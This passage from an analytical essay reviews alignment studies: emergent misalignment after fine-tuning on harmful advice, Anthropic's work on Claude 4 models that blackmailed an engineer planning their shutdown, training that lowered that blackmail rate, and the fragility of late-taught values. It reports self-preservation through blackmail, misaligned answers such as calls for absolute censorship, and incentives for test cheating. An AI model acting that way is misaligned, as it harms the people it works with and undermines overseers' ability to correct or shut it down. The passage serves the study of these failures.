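Tice and colleagues gave the test to four of their models, including the one trained throughout on text about well-behaved AI. They fine-tuned each on conversations in which an assistant gives subtly harmful advice about health, money or extreme sports, then asked unrelated questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. After training on risky financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave an answer recommending absolute censorship. Another model's answer, after the medical advice, was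 that men should make most of the decisions in society. All four models gave harmful answers after each kind of advice, and none of the differences in their earlier training text about AI consistently prevented this.

This is the clearest failure of Aydin and colleagues' prediction that early values would be hard to dislodge. The experiment included examples of good behavior from the start of training, and their effect survived ordinary post-training, but training on a small set of bad financial advice undid it. However, the examples were documents about well-behaved AI, which lack the single "I" that was supposed to tie a model's skills to its values. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal.

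Emergent misalignment also suggests a problem with the proposal. If training a model on a lesson about money can change what it says about politics, its behavior in different areas must already be connected. Aydin and colleagues want to strengthen such connections so that good values protect the model's behavior in every area. But the same connections can also spread the effects of bad training, and a model with a more unified character might go wrong in every area at once.

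Earlier training seems to influence where the damage appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well it would behave on that question afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried for the narrow training taught the bad advice equally well while clearly sparing the rest of the model's behaviour. Earlier training may therefore make some behaviours more vulnerable than others without protecting the model overall.

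### Teaching a constitution late

Anthropic has tried to teach its models a whole character after pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In a fictional office scenario, the models read emails showing that an engineer planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and they sometimes blackmailed him.

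Kutasov and colleagues trace this largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover situations in which a model acts by itself with tools such as email. They think the model therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to the behavior that pretraining had taught it to predict from an AI in such a story. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

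One remedy was the training on machine-written documents and stories described earlier. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none dealt with blackmail. With the largest and best set of texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues saw little benefit from training on fiction, but their models were much smaller, and the stories used here also described the characters' reasons and feelings.

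The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and further improvement followed. But this was a gentle test of stability, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. The harder case is the programmer whose bonus depends on passing tests, because the bonus gives the programmer a reason to be dishonest. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

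Experiments with chat training show how much the effect of late training can depend on its content. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

In the most efficient training conversations, which looked nothing like the test, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved test behavior as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. Many parents would agree that a child learns less from "don't hit her" than from an explanation of why hitting hurts. But parents normally give that explanation to a small child, while these models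 were trained on it after they had been trained on a large amount of internet text.

This is good evidence that late lessons can carry over to new situations. It does not show that late lessons are as good as early ones, because Kutasov and colleagues did not try putting the same texts into pretraining. Anthropic also tested its own models, and the researchers call for other laboratories to repeat the work. They also found that a trained model's answers about what Claude thinks differed from its answers about what it thinks itself. This suggests that the model has not fully adopted the values it was taught, like a child who can recite her family's rules but answers differently when asked for her own opinion.

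A smaller experiment shows that values taught late in training can disappear quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught compassion for animals to a model with 8 billion parameters. Some copies were trained on about 3,000 invented reports in which institutions that considered animal welfare got better results, and others on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 moral problems about animals, the first group scored 77% and the second 40%. The first group's advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

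In this part of the experiment, both groups started from a model that had already been through post-training, so it compares two kinds of text rather than early and late training. The comparison is also uneven, because the first group learned from about 5 million tokens on the subject and the second from about 190,000. Elsewhere, Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival through later training among their findings, which is hard to reconcile with the disappearance they report.

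The lesson about animals in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work disappeared after a few thousand further examples, while the late lessons in Tice and colleagues' work lasted through two million. Both were taught late, so late training cannot explain the gap. Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as much text and adjusted the whole network, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only a small add-on to the network. Either the amount of text or the training method could explain the gap.

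### Answers, refusals and character

These experiments measure values almost entirely through multiple-choice answers, refusals and invented dilemmas. A model that picks the honest option for its successor may have learned only which option people prefer. Tice and colleagues checked that their questions detect something real. After training on bad advice, models that gave alarming answers in conversation also did badly on the multiple-choice test. But a good score on that test does not show whether a model cares about anything.

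Refusals are even further from values, since refusing to help a poisoner is only a small part of caring whether people live. Sam and colleagues counted a model as safe if it did not help with harmful requests, and a model could do that by avoiding certain subjects. They checked for this with ordinary requests, and models that had started early were slightly more willing to help with those, so they were not just refusing everything.

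*Open Character Training* (2025) uses written constitutions to give models one of 11 personas in post-training, then tests whether a classifier can identify the persona from the model's answers to adversarial prompts. This comes closer to measuring value stability because it checks whether a character persists under pressure. However, a persona is partly a way of talking, and a model could keep talking that way while acting against the persona's values.

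The results fit the predictions of the humans-only claim somewhat better than those of the substitute claim. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' work involved no relationship, no staging and no protected period for making mistakes, yet their effect survived a good deal of later training. It did not survive the bad advice, so these models did not have stable values in the full sense. A supporter of the substitute claim can say that they failed because nothing in their training served the function of a childhood. This is still untested, because no one has given the same bad advice to a similar model whose training did serve that function.

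The same gap limits what we can conclude from the models people use every day. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in their tests, while its predecessors sometimes did. None of these models had a childhood, so its absence cannot explain the difference. Even years of good behavior from a frontier model, or one terrible act, would not show whether a raised model would have behaved differently. To find out, a developer would have to train two models that differed only in whether they were raised.
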